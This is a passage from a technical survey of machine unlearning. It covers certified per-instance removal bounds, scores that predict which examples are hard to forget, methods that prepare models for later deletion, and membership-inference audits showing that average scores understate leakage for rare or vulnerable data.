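*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, October 2026) guarantees removal instead of only predicting how difficult it will be. Its method fixes the number of unlearning steps and the desired $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then calculates how much noise a particular deletion needs. Under this method, a hard example is one that needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

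The method is simplest when the original training has no noise. At training step $k$, the example shifts the weights by $\Delta_k$, the step size times the length of its gradient. For a smooth convex model with a suitable step size, an update on the same data never moves two models further apart. It multiplies the distance between them by a factor of at most $c$, which is no greater than 1. After $T$ steps, the models trained with and without the example are therefore at most

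$$\tilde{N} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} c^{\,T-1-k}\,\Delta_k$$

apart. The noise needed to hide the example is proportional to $\tilde{N}$, and the developer only has to store one running total per example.

The guarantee compares the unlearned model with one trained without the example and then put through the same noisy steps. This differs slightly from the usual comparison with a plain retrained model, but it means the original training doesn't need noise.

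The result covers any smooth convex model when training is noiseless, but only ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) when training is noisy. Benarroch and colleagues extended both cases to groups of examples and to batches that repeat in a fixed order. They leave deep networks as an open problem, although a developer can use the method on a final linear layer trained on top of a frozen network.

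The experiments used two such layers. One used ridge regression to estimate depth in metres from 38,400 patches of indoor photographs. The other classified 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and was 98.1% accurate before unlearning. In the table, "uniform" noise is the amount that the hardest training example needs.

| | Depth estimation | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median reduction in noise | 11-fold | 161-fold |
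| Uniform noise, ε = 0.1 | error of 24.1 m | 41.8% accuracy |
| Noise set per example, ε = 0.1 | median error of 2.3 m | 95.2% average accuracy |
| Uniform noise, ε = 1 | error of 3.0 m | 82.0% accuracy |
| Noise set per example, ε = 1 | median error of 0.61 m | 97.8% average accuracy |

The real depths were all under 10 metres, so an average error of 24 metres makes the model useless. At the stricter guarantee, even noise set for each example considerably damaged the depth model.

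The hardest examples gain little. On CIFAR-10, the noise fell by less than a factor of 2.2 for all 173 training images that the model still misclassified. Such images would have memorization scores near zero, yet they kept influencing the weights throughout training. To check the calculated influence, Benarroch and colleagues retrained the model without each of eight images in turn. The actual shift in the weights varied about 2,000-fold across the images, and the bound was never more than 2.6 times too large.

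Adjusting the noise also weakens privacy, because the noise level reveals how influential the deleted example was. In the depth experiment, rounding the noise level up to one of seven fixed values would limit this leak to less than three bits while at most doubling the noise.

### How large models differ

The step bound assumes a smooth loss, which rules out ResNet-18 because its units switch on abruptly, but the ranking held anyway. $C$ is a bigger problem because, for non-convex models, the proof by Chien and colleagues involves a constant that can grow with $e^{2R^2/\eta\sigma^2}$, where $R$ is the radius of the ball that contains the weights. With $R = 1$ and $\eta\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this is $e^{200}$, so the guaranteed progress per step could be practically zero.

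Chien and colleagues therefore tested their method only on logistic regression, where removing 100 examples at once took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining.

Developers generally train large models without adding noise. Hardware introduces small random differences between runs, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say that using these differences to justify their method is an open problem. Developers also typically stop training large language models well before the weights settle into a final distribution, so the $r_1$ and $r_2$ terms could be large.

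Fine-tuning on the retain set is another poor fit for language models, because that set can be trillions of tokens. Developers more often use methods such as gradient ascent or NPO with a small sample of retained data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* points out that the efficient methods with guarantees for convex models use no ascent steps, while the common mixtures of ascent and descent have no guarantee and no clear stopping point.

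Without noise, fine-tuning may not remove anything. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) analyzed linear regression with more weights than examples and found that the loss on the forget set stays at zero during fine-tuning, while a retrained model has a loss above zero. A model that already fits the retain set perfectly gets no gradient from it, so its weights don't change. The ResNet models did forget under ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because weight decay and random batches kept changing their weights.

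### Which of the four causes the theory explains

The theory explains memorization best. If an example's privacy loss is small, models trained with and without it behave almost the same, so its memorization score must also be small. Heavily memorized examples must therefore have a high privacy loss, and the bound allows more removal steps when privacy loss is high.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies whether unlearning updates push the weights out of the solution they have settled into. It finds instead that stronger memorization can make forgetting easier. The two results are compatible, because a prediction that has to move further can also be easier to move.

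The single-example bound covers removing only one copy of a repeated example. If a poem appears ten times, the privacy loss of one copy limits the effect of removing that copy, and may be small when the other nine remain. The group version by Benarroch and colleagues can cover all ten copies in a convex model. Identical copies have identical gradients, so at any given weights their combined gradient is ten times that of one copy. But the model also fits a repeated example sooner, which shrinks the gradients and partly offsets this increase.

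Resemblance to retained data matters only indirectly, because an example that resembles many others soon has a small gradient and therefore a low privacy loss. The bound has no term for entanglement, since a small gap to the retrained model limits extra damage to similar examples. The damage that entanglement causes under gradient ascent needs a separate explanation.

The privacy loss also can't explain why early examples fade, since a large gradient early in training adds about as much to it as an equally large one near the end. In the sum $\tilde{N}$, earlier shifts count less when $c$ is below 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $c$ was 0.99935, so a shift in the first of the 1,000 training steps counted about half as much as an equal shift in the last. This agrees with the fading that researchers measured in pretraining, but the proof depends on a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

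## How early can difficulty be predicted?

A developer who knew in advance which deletion requests would be hard could leave some examples out of training, choose a suitable removal method for others, and plan to retrain when nothing else would work. The per-instance privacy loss is one possible warning, available as soon as training ends. Other scores require a trial removal, and a few could be calculated before training starts. Researchers have tested the earlier predictions less against real removals.

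### After a trial removal

The surest way to find out how hard an example is to remove is to try removing it from a copy of the model. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, did this one image at a time with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They removed the images using gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn. They scored each removal by combining the change in the model's confidence on the removed image with the change in its confidence on test images.

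They then checked six possible signs of difficulty. Four followed the outcome score for at least some methods: accuracy on other images after removal, how far the weights moved, the number of passes needed, and the result of a membership inference attack. The other two were the image's distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another, and its similarity to the rest of the training data. Neither showed a clear relationship with difficulty, but they were the only two that a developer could calculate without running the removal first.

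Distance to the boundary had seemed promising because a small change to the model should be enough to change the label of an image near the boundary. Rizwan and colleagues estimated this distance by searching for the smallest change to the image that would change the model's answer and, separately, by treating the last layer as a linear classifier. Both estimates are approximate, so a better one might still reveal a relationship. Some unlearning methods work by moving the boundary, but their tests mostly involved removing whole classes or clusters, not single images.

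A later paper, *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, incorrectly lists closeness to the decision boundary and the measure of similar training examples among the four factors that Rizwan and colleagues found. Rizwan and colleagues report no clear correlation for either one. The mistake may come from an earlier version of their paper.

For gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, the outcome score's correlation with the change in confidence on test images was at least 0.97 in absolute value on every dataset. A "hard" image for these methods was therefore one whose removal damaged the rest of the model, so test accuracy after removal unsurprisingly predicted the score well. With SalUn on the house numbers, the score instead followed the change in confidence on the removed image. The experiments didn't include a retrained model, so they don't show which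 images were hardest to remove when the standard is matching a model retrained without them.

### The loss of the trained model

The simplest score to calculate after training is the model's loss on each example. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence*, used it to decide the order in which to remove images. They had found that images with a high privacy risk, meaning those that attacks could most easily reconstruct or identify as training data, were "easier" to forget. Loss rose with this risk, so they used loss as a substitute for it.

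The paper counts images as easier to unlearn if the model's accuracy on them falls further, whereas the usual measure is how closely the model matches a retrained one. On CIFAR-100, it compared 100 high-risk images, which a membership inference attack identified easily, with 100 random ones. The original model classified all of them correctly. After gradient ascent, its accuracy was 70% on the high-risk images and 95% on the random ones, so the paper counts the high-risk images as easier. But a retrained model got 52% and 82% right, which leaves gaps of 18 and 13 points. By the usual measure, the high-risk images were slightly harder.

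An image with a high loss can therefore be easy or hard to remove, depending on whether success means changing the model's answers or matching the retrained model. The loss is useful as a predictor only once we specify which of these outcomes it should predict.

The Memory Removal Difficulty score also comes from the trained model. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* introduced it as a substitute for the distance that the weights move during unlearning, which can't be measured without running the removal. An early version used the absolute change in a text's probability. This made already improbable texts look harder to remove than they were, because their probability had little room to fall, and the final version corrects for it.

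### Comparing internal pathways

A more elaborate approach is to examine how the model produces its answer. A circuit is the set of internal connections that matter most for a particular prediction. Researchers can test a connection by replacing its signal with the one from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with "are" in place of "is", and measuring how much the output changes. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* estimates the effects from gradients.

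The paper's score, circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD), compares an example's circuit with two references:

1. Find a set of easy examples and a set of hard ones with a two-level search like the one for worst-case forget sets. Repeat the unlearning runs with five random seeds and keep only the examples that appear every time.
2. Find the circuit for each set in the original model. These are the easy and hard references.
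3. Find the circuit for a new example and measure its similarity to each reference, $s_E$ for easy and $s_H$ for hard.
4. Combine the two similarities:

$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

An example whose circuit has a similarity of 0.6 to the easy reference and 0.9 to the hard one scores 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit matches the easy reference, and 1 means it matches the hard one.

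The main test used TOFU's invented authors. The paper replaced the usual forget set with one chosen for either high or low CUD scores, and kept the unlearning settings the same. The table gives "unlearning efficacy", which rises as the model's answers overlap less with the ones it learned. Efficacy was 22.0 before unlearning. GradDiff combines gradient ascent and descent, much like NegGrad+.

| | Usual set | Hard set | Easy set |
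|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

On average, the hard set lowered efficacy by 14.1 points and the easy set raised it by 3.3. Removing the hard set also left performance on retained data 2.4 points lower than removing the usual set did. The order was the same for all four methods, even though the search for the references used only the GradDiff loss. When the researchers repeated the search with UNDIAL's loss, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones. Text length was almost unrelated to the score.

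The circuits for easy examples relied more on a small number of shared connections, mostly in the early and middle layers. The circuits for hard examples used a wider variety of connections, often closer to the output. The paper suggests that removal methods can disrupt a few shared connections more easily than many scattered ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, since the researchers didn't change the circuits to see whether removal became easier.

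The scores may also partly separate authors rather than individual facts. The paper lists the most common word pairs in each set to check that the sets didn't reflect particular topics. Most of these pairs are names, and the names mostly differ between the sets. "Kalkidan Abera" and "Hina Ameen" are common in the hard set, and "Elvin Mammadov" is common in the easy one. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a model might have learned some authors more thoroughly than others.

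As the paper says, CUD can be computed for a new deletion request before unlearning, but only after someone has found the two references, which takes repeated unlearning runs on the same model. The developer does these runs once and can then score many requests. Finding circuits also takes a lot of compute, and the paper recommends doing it for the forget set but not for the whole retain set.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), which shares two authors with the CUD paper, tried to connect these scores to the shape of the loss by measuring how smoothly the loss changes along a curve through weight space. The loss had more and higher barriers along the curve for the hard TOFU set than for the easy one. But the paper assumed that CUD had correctly sorted the examples into hard and easy sets, so the result shows that the two measures agree, not that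 either predicts difficulty on other data.

### Calculating the effect of retraining

For linear regression, it is possible to calculate what retraining would do without retraining. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, used this to design scores for larger models. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\theta_r$ the retrained ones. For any inputs $X_a$, retraining changes the model's predictions by

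$$X_a\theta_r - X_a\theta = \frac{1}{n}K_{af}\,e_f, \qquad K_{af} = X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $X_f$ holds the inputs of the forget set, and $e_f$ holds the original model's errors on them. $H_r$ describes how tightly the retained data constrain the weights in each direction. $K_{af}$ is called leverage, or "self-leverage" when $X_a$ is the forget set. Self-leverage is high when the retained data do little to determine the prediction. If $X_a$ is the retain set, $K_{af}$ is "cross-leverage", which measures how far changes on the forget set spread to the retained data.

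If the original model's error on an example is 0.1 and the example's self-leverage divided by $n$ is 4, retraining without it moves the prediction by 0.4 and the error becomes 0.5. If the example resembles many others and that ratio is 0.05, the prediction moves by only 0.005. This reproduces the contrast between memorized images and typical ones.

The paper also works out where a combination of ascent and descent would end up. If $\rho$ is the strength of the ascent and $k$ is the self-leverage divided by $n$, the final prediction on a single example misses the retrained one by

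$$\frac{\rho k}{1-\rho k}$$

times the retrained model's error. For the example with $k = 4$, a $\rho$ of 0.1 gives an overshoot of about 0.33. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.2 raises it to 2. High-leverage examples are therefore easy to over-forget, and the safe strength depends on the forget set.

In small image models, a version of these formulas predicted the pattern of the remaining gaps well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set, but only for solutions extremely close to the retrained model. The formulas didn't work for plain gradient ascent, which ended up far from that model.

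The test on a language model is closer to what a developer would need. The researchers calculated approximate leverage scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, before any unlearning. They then ran three unlearning methods with three random seeds each and measured the gap between each example's loss after unlearning and its loss under the retrained model. The table shows how well the scores ranked these gaps, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The "simple" columns use loss for the examples to forget, and either loss or gradient length for the examples to keep. The values in these columns are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

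| Method and size of forget set | To forget, leverage | To forget, simple | To keep, leverage | To keep, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 40 examples | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff, 200 examples | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| NPO, 40 examples | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| NPO, 200 examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO, 200 examples | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The scores had some predictive value, and they predicted damage to retained examples better than they predicted the gap on the examples to forget. But they did only about as well as the simple measures, and usually worse for retained examples. They also weren't calibrated. In a related test of how far each example's loss moved from its original value, the typical error was 60–80% of the movement even after the researchers rescaled the scores to fit. A developer could use the scores to decide which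 examples to check first, but not to estimate how large the remaining gap will be.

Another result from *Loss is Not Behavior* suggests why prediction is difficult. The researchers ranked 200 examples by the retrained model's loss on them, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Before unlearning, this ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the gap, because the original model's losses were all small. The correlation fell to 0.91 after 12 steps of GradDiff, 0.25 after 31, and 0.09 after 60. By then the average gaps had started to grow again, which suggests that the method had over-forgotten. This was a single run, but it shows that an example's initial distance from the target may be a poor guide to its final distance. Scores that stand in for memorization mostly estimate the initial distance.

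### Signals from the training run

Some scores use information from training, so a developer has to record it at the time or save checkpoints. The best-known example is the confidence proxy that Zhao and colleagues used in place of the memorization score, which is lower for images that the model memorized. When they built forget sets from this proxy, the low-confidence sets were again the hardest to remove for most methods. The pattern also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, with both ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

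The proxy is practical because it needs no extra models. But it has the same limits as the memorization score, and the evidence compares large groups of images, not individual ones. The privacy loss measure from Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues identified slow-to-remove images somewhat better.

In principle, a developer could calculate either score halfway through training and update it later. Researchers have studied this kind of early prediction much more for memorization than for removal.

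### Forecasting memorization

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues used smaller models and partly trained ones to try to predict which sequences a large language model would memorize once fully trained. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), they concluded that their method wasn't good enough and challenged others to improve on it.

Later forecasts have done better in easier settings. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) made its predictions after 20% to 40% of the first pass through the data. Including scoring every example, the forecast took about as much compute as two-thirds of a pass. Measuring memorization directly required 100 extra models and about 150 times as much compute.

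*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) used partial recitation as a warning sign of memorization. After each pass of fine-tuning, the researchers checked how many short word sequences the model could reproduce from each training text. Texts that the model later memorized in full often showed a large rise in the early passes. Much of the memorization happened before the validation score reached its best value, so stopping at that point would have been too late to prevent it.

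Eichin and colleagues studied memorization during the pretraining of Pythia models. After 10,000 training steps, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens correctly in passages that it would eventually memorize, almost twice the share for the comparison passages. The researchers then used a simple classifier to identify the memorized passages from information at a single checkpoint, namely the current loss and several measures of how training affects the passage. One of these measures, "self-alignment", is how closely an update from training on the passage matches the direction that would lower the loss on it. The classifier performed better with these measures than with loss alone, particularly for larger models and early in training.

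The test used 128 passages, half of which the model had memorized. In a real training set, the proportion would be much smaller. Suppose 1% of passages end up memorized and a classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 memorized ones but also wrongly flag 495 of the others, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

The labels used to check these predictions are also uncertain. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce about 10–20% of the passages on an existing list of memorized passages. The outputs usually differed by only a few tokens, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. A strict test for exact recitation can therefore give different results for the same model.

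More importantly, all these forecasts predict memorization. A passage that the model will recite word for word will clearly take some work to remove, but the forecast doesn't show how quickly gradient ascent will remove it or how much else the process will damage. In the translation experiment, the canaries were hard to remove by one of those two measures and easy by the other.

### What the data can show before training

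Before training starts, a developer has only the data, the training plan and perhaps an older model. No published study seems to have tested directly whether these can predict how hard an example will be to remove. Such a test would rank examples by predicted difficulty, train the model, remove the examples and compare the results with the ranking. Rizwan and colleagues likewise wrote that no index had been shown to forecast the outcome of unlearning. The assessment of four possible signals below therefore relies on indirect evidence.

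Duplicate count is the best-supported predictor of difficulty, with evidence from the Hubble models and the invented biographies. But it isn't enough to predict how hard a single text will be to remove. In the Pythia experiment, one comparison group consisted of passages that appeared more than five times but that the final model still couldn't recite.

Co-occurrence counts, such as how often a country and its capital appear close together, can similarly predict difficulty for facts that appear in many different wordings. They predicted which facts were hard to remove from OLMo, though perhaps only because they reflect how well known a fact is. If so, they can still be useful for rough forecasts, but deleting some of a fact's mentions may not make it easier to remove.

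The probability an older model assigns to a text can indicate how unusual the text is. If the probability is very low, a new model will probably have to memorize the text to predict it well. But in the translation experiment such sentences were slightly easier to remove, so a low probability would predict a larger starting gap and less collateral damage. This measure also requires that the older model wasn't trained on the text, which is hard to guarantee for anything taken from the web.

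The planned position in training is the least certain of the four. Texts seen only early in pretraining tend to fade, while the last dataset used in fine-tuning usually took the longest to forget. Between those extremes, difficulty may not rise steadily with later position. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites evidence that models take in new sequences most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, rather than at the very start. Position also helps little when copies of a text are scattered through the run.

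These signals can also conflict. A text repeated hundreds of times early in training has a high count, but its effect has time to fade, while an unusual text that appears once at the end has a low count and little time to fade. Without a direct test, there is no good way to decide how to weight the signals.

### Preparing the model for later removal

A developer can try to make examples easier to remove instead of predicting which ones will be hard. *Ready2Unlearn* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by rehearsing the removal during training. The developer first divides the data into "revocable" examples, which someone may later ask to remove, and "stable" ones. User-provided data might be revocable, for example, and public reference works stable.

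At each training step, the method makes a temporary copy of the model and applies one step of gradient ascent to some revocable examples. It then checks how well this practice removal worked and adjusts the real model so that the next one would work better. With $\mathrm{GA}(\theta)$ for the weights after the practice step, training minimizes

$$-L(\mathrm{GA}(\theta); D_f) + \lambda_1 L(\mathrm{GA}(\theta); D_r) + \lambda_2 L(\mathrm{GA}(\theta); D_{rc}) + \lambda_3 L(\theta; D)$$

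The first term rewards a high loss on the revocable data $D_f$ after the practice removal. The second rewards a low loss on the stable data $D_r$, and the third rewards a low loss on "recovery" data $D_{rc}$, which resemble the revocable data in style, so that removal targets what is distinctive about the revocable examples. The last term maintains the model's performance on its ordinary task, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. This objective is meant to leave the weights at a point where the loss on the revocable data rises steeply nearby, so that a few steps of gradient ascent are enough to remove those data.

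In tests with handwritten digits and medical images, each class in turn was the revocable data. When accuracy on that class had fallen to 50% in the prepared models, it still averaged about 75% in models trained by other methods. The prepared models also kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. Four language models of up to 3 billion parameters, tested on books and news, also forgot in fewer steps when prepared. Preparation made training take 13.7% longer on average.

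The advantage depends on when the preparation happens and how long it lasts. Duan and colleagues trained a digit classifier for 20 passes and used Ready2Unlearn for only four of them, placed in the first, second, third or last quarter of training. Later preparation generally made removal faster, because ordinary training afterwards partly undid earlier preparation. Even preparation in the first quarter was better than none. In another test, they used the method for periods ranging from the last 2 passes to all 20, and longer preparation made removal faster.

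A developer with a limited budget should therefore prepare the model near the end of training. The preparation may need repeating after another round of fine-tuning. The paper tested timing only on handwritten digits, so the preparation could fade at a different rate in a large language model.

The developer has to guess which data people will ask to remove, as when reserving part of a network for biology, but the method tolerates some wrong guesses. When Duan and colleagues mixed data they meant to keep into the revocable group, the prepared models lost a little more accuracy but still did better than unprepared ones. Making the revocable group more diverse also increased the damage, though the effect levelled off as they added more classes.

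"Easier to remove" in these experiments mainly means that the loss on the revocable data rises faster. Duan and colleagues didn't compare their results with a retrained model, and some of their targets are well above the loss a retrained model would have. In the language tests, they compared methods when the loss first passed 20. Guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so a model with a loss of 20 is confidently wrong. Reaching that point faster could make over-forgetting more likely unless the developer stops early.

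The preparation is also specific to gradient ascent, and it reduces the damage but does not prevent it. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the revocable class fell from 98% to 57%, while accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 76%. Raising $\lambda_1$, the weight on the stable data, preserved more accuracy on the other digits but slowed the forgetting.

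## What does an average removal score hide?

Most removal scores are averages over a whole forget set. Suppose a method removes 1,000 examples, and call the share of an example's original effect that remains its "trace". The method leaves a trace of 1% for 950 examples and 60% for the other 50. The average is

$$\frac{950 \times 1\% + 50 \times 60\%}{1{,}000} = 3.95\%$$

A second method has a slightly worse average, but it leaves only 4% for every example. If each example belongs to a different person, the first method fails one person in 20, and the good results for everyone else don't help that person.

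### Why random forget sets are mostly easy

Researchers usually test unlearning on random training examples. Zhao and colleagues note that the vast majority of training images have low memorization scores, so a random set consists mostly of images that need little or no removal. On the random CIFAR-10 sets that Fan and colleagues tested, the original model, with no unlearning, would have come within about 6 points of the retrained model's accuracy.

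*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that real deletion requests are often not random and come from varied sources. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta, Jung and colleagues explain that people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. If researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people are more likely to ask. Their examples are also likely to be the ones that left the strongest traces in the model.

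### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The formal definition of unlearning limits how far the unlearned and retrained models may differ. For a fixed $\delta$, let $\varepsilon(D,S)$ be the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies the definition for dataset $D$ and forget set $S$. The two kinds of guarantee are then

$$\text{worst case: } \sup_{D,\ |S|\le m}\varepsilon(D,S)\le\varepsilon_0$$

$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\varepsilon(D,S)\big]\le\varepsilon_0$$

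where $m$ is the largest allowed forget set and the average runs over forget sets drawn at random from $D$.

A worst-case guarantee covers every person who asks for their data to be removed, however unusual that data is. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) proves that such a guarantee also limits the success of any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attacker guessing whether data was unlearned or never trained on, when both are equally likely, is right at most 52.5% of the time.

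One person can conclude much less from an average-case guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ averages 0.1 over 100 people, 99 of them could have an $\varepsilon$ of zero and one could have an $\varepsilon$ of 10, at which an attacker could be right more than 99.99% of the time. The average does limit how many people can be badly off. If the average trace is 3.95%, at most 6.6% of people can have a trace of 60% or more. But nobody can tell from the average whether they are among them.

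Developers rarely have a useful worst-case guarantee for a deep network. For simpler models, Benarroch and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee, a certificate for the particular example that someone wants to remove.

Even a worst-case guarantee may hold only if people choose their deletion requests without seeing the model. Gupta and colleagues show how such a guarantee can fail for the exact method that splits the data into shards. Suppose the published predictions reveal which shard held each person's record, and everyone in one shard then asks for deletion. Retraining from scratch would spread the remaining records over all the shards, but the sharded system now has an empty shard, so its distribution differs from that of a retrained system. Gupta and colleagues used this weakness to attack sharded systems trained on three image datasets. They also proved that a guarantee for requests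 made independently of the published outputs extends to requests that depend on them, if those outputs hide the system's internal random choices well enough.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) similarly warns against trusting several standard definitions of unlearning when removal requests depend on the model. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) tested the related case where one person or a coordinated group makes several requests. Its membership attacks suggest that certifying each request separately protects independent requests as promised, but may not protect dependent ones.

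### Forgetting rare personal details

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much random forget sets understate the risk to people with unusual data. (They are not the group that built the Hubble models.) By "minority" they mean any part of the data with a rare value of some attribute, demographic or not.

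One of the datasets contained about 536,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. A random 1% of the emails would therefore have only a 1% chance of including the Allentown code.

They compared three kinds of forget set:

- **Random:** randomly chosen emails that contain phone numbers.
- **Canary:** the same emails, but with every area code changed to 484. The rest of the text is identical, so any difference must come from the area code.
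- **Minority:** real emails with the rarest area codes.

They repeated the test with email domains in the Enron data and with the year of judgment in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models, both from before 2024, were GPT-2 (117 million parameters), with 10,000 training texts, and Llama-2 7B, with 50,000. Each forget set was about 1% of the training data, and each unlearning method could use at most as much computation as ten passes over the forget set.

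To measure what remained, Wei and colleagues used the AUC of a membership inference attack, which is the chance that it ranks a forget-set text above a fresh one. Their privacy leakage score compares this chance for the unlearned and retrained models:

$$\mathrm{PL}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}$$

A score of zero is ideal, a positive score means a trace remains, and a negative score means over-forgetting. The table lists the scores for phone numbers under an attack based on the model's loss.

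| | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, canary | GPT-2, minority | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, canary | Llama-2, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Retraining the last layers only | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Fine-tuning the last layers only | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.057 | 0.236 | 0.168 |
| Random label | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 | −0.242 | −0.084 | −0.055 |
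| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 | −0.074 | −0.184 | −0.040 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.104 |

For GPT-2, every method left more leakage on the canary and minority sets than on the random set. Leakage was 42% to 92% higher for all methods except retraining the last layers, where it was as much as 362% higher because the random score was close to zero. Across both models, three attributes and three attacks, testing on the random set understated leakage by at least 20% in most comparisons.

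Gradient ascent and random labelling were exceptions on the phone-number emails in Llama-2, where they over-forgot the random set more than the other two. On the court cases, gradient ascent did the opposite, scoring −0.046 on the random set and −0.624 on the minority set.

Before any unlearning, GPT-2 leaked 79% more about the minority emails than about the random ones, as the top row of the table shows. Random labelling removed about 38% of the leakage from each set, and gradient ascent removed 53% from the random set and 63% from the minority set. In proportion, these two methods worked about as well on rare details as on common ones. SCRUB did worse on the rare details, removing 12% of the leakage from the random set and only 6% from the minority set. All three methods left more leakage for the minority set, and the remaining leakage is what matters to the person who asked for removal.

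The score may exaggerate some differences. For rare email domains, one attack gave GPT-2 a leakage score of 1.468 before unlearning. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the retrained model's AUC must have been 0.41 or less, which is worse than guessing (0.5). The score divides by this AUC, so a low AUC raises the score. All the canaries in the phone test had the same area code, so they resemble a small group more than isolated individuals. All the experiments used a single random seed.

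Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst score of the three sets and the worst language-modelling performance. Langevin unlearning gave the best balance by that standard, but it adds noise during the original training, which may reduce leakage before anyone asks for deletion.

### Testing each example separately

A score for 100 rare emails is still an average over 100 emails. Hayes and colleagues had already argued in 2024 for testing every example separately. An ordinary membership inference attack uses one rule for all examples, such as "a confidence above 95% means the model trained on it". That rule works badly if models are always confident about one image and never about another. Their attack, U-LiRA, sets a separate rule for each image:

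1. Train many models with the image and unlearn it from them. Train many others without it.
2. Record each model's confidence in the correct label, and fit one bell curve to the unlearned group and another to the group that never trained on the image.
3. For a new model, check which of the two curves makes its confidence more likely.

The experiment used 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method was run on 40 forget sets per classifier, with 200 images from a single class in each set. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best ordinary attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or fine-tuning with sparse weights, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the ordinary attack.

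Results varied a lot between images, and every unlearning method made some of the removed ones *easier* to identify than before. After NegGrad+, U-LiRA also did better on nearly 70% of the retained images. Each classifier trained on only 25,000 images, without the usual random cropping and flipping, and reached just 73% accuracy on new images, so these models may have memorized more than better-trained ones would.

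Hayes and colleagues then tried unlearning random strings from PaLM 2 while dropping each string from the updates once its probability fell to the level expected of a model that had never trained on it. Many of these strings kept becoming less likely anyway, probably because removing the others taught the model to give every random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

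### Hard examples among easy ones

In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) built on U-LiRA with an attack called RULI and chose the images differently. "Vulnerable" images were those that a membership inference attack identified most easily before unlearning, and "protected" images were the hardest to identify. The table shows how many of the unlearned CIFAR-10 images RULI found while wrongly flagging 1% of the images that the model had never trained on; guessing would find 1% of the unlearned images.

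| | Random images | Vulnerable images only | Vulnerable images in a mixed set | Protected images in a mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with sparse weights | 1% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 6% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
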